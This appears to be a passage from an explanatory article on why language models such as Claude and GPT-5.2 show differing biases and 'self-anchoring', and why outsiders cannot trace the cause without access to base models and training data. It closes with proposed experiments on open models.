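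The directions were almost unrelated in the two models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, so even directions with the same function would probably look unrelated, and the low similarity doesn't show that the models represent the biases differently. The amount by which steering reduced bias was correlated between the models (*r* = 0.62), which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the models are organised in a similar way. Part of that correlation may arise because stronger steering has more effect in any model.

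### Why Claude's and GPT's drift remains unexplained

Swapping post-training data between Claude and GPT would require both base models, both datasets and enough computing power to train each combination several times. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base models or the training data behind their commercial assistants. Itzhak and colleagues could include GPT-4 only as a reference point because they had no base version to compare it with. Finding circuits and steering a model also require access to its internal activity, but customers receive only text and sometimes a few token probabilities.

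Outsiders can still compare versions and reasoning settings to see whether behaviour changed. They may not be able to tell why it changed, because a developer may alter the pretraining text, the post-training and the reasoning method in the same release.

Harshavardhan's explanation for the proposed forms of self-anchoring is that training taught Claude to hedge and GPT-5.2 to trust repeated claims. This remains a conjecture, because the same results could come from differences between their base models or from chance in a single training run. Large commercial runs may be more stable than the small ones in the seed experiment, but only the developers can check this.

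Open models allow a more direct test. Researchers could take base and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma and compare token confidence when the model's first answer is visible and when it is hidden, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If self-anchoring appeared only after tuning, they could swap the instruction data between families to see whether its direction depended on the data or the base model. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare their own models in the same way, using copies saved before and after each stage of post-training.
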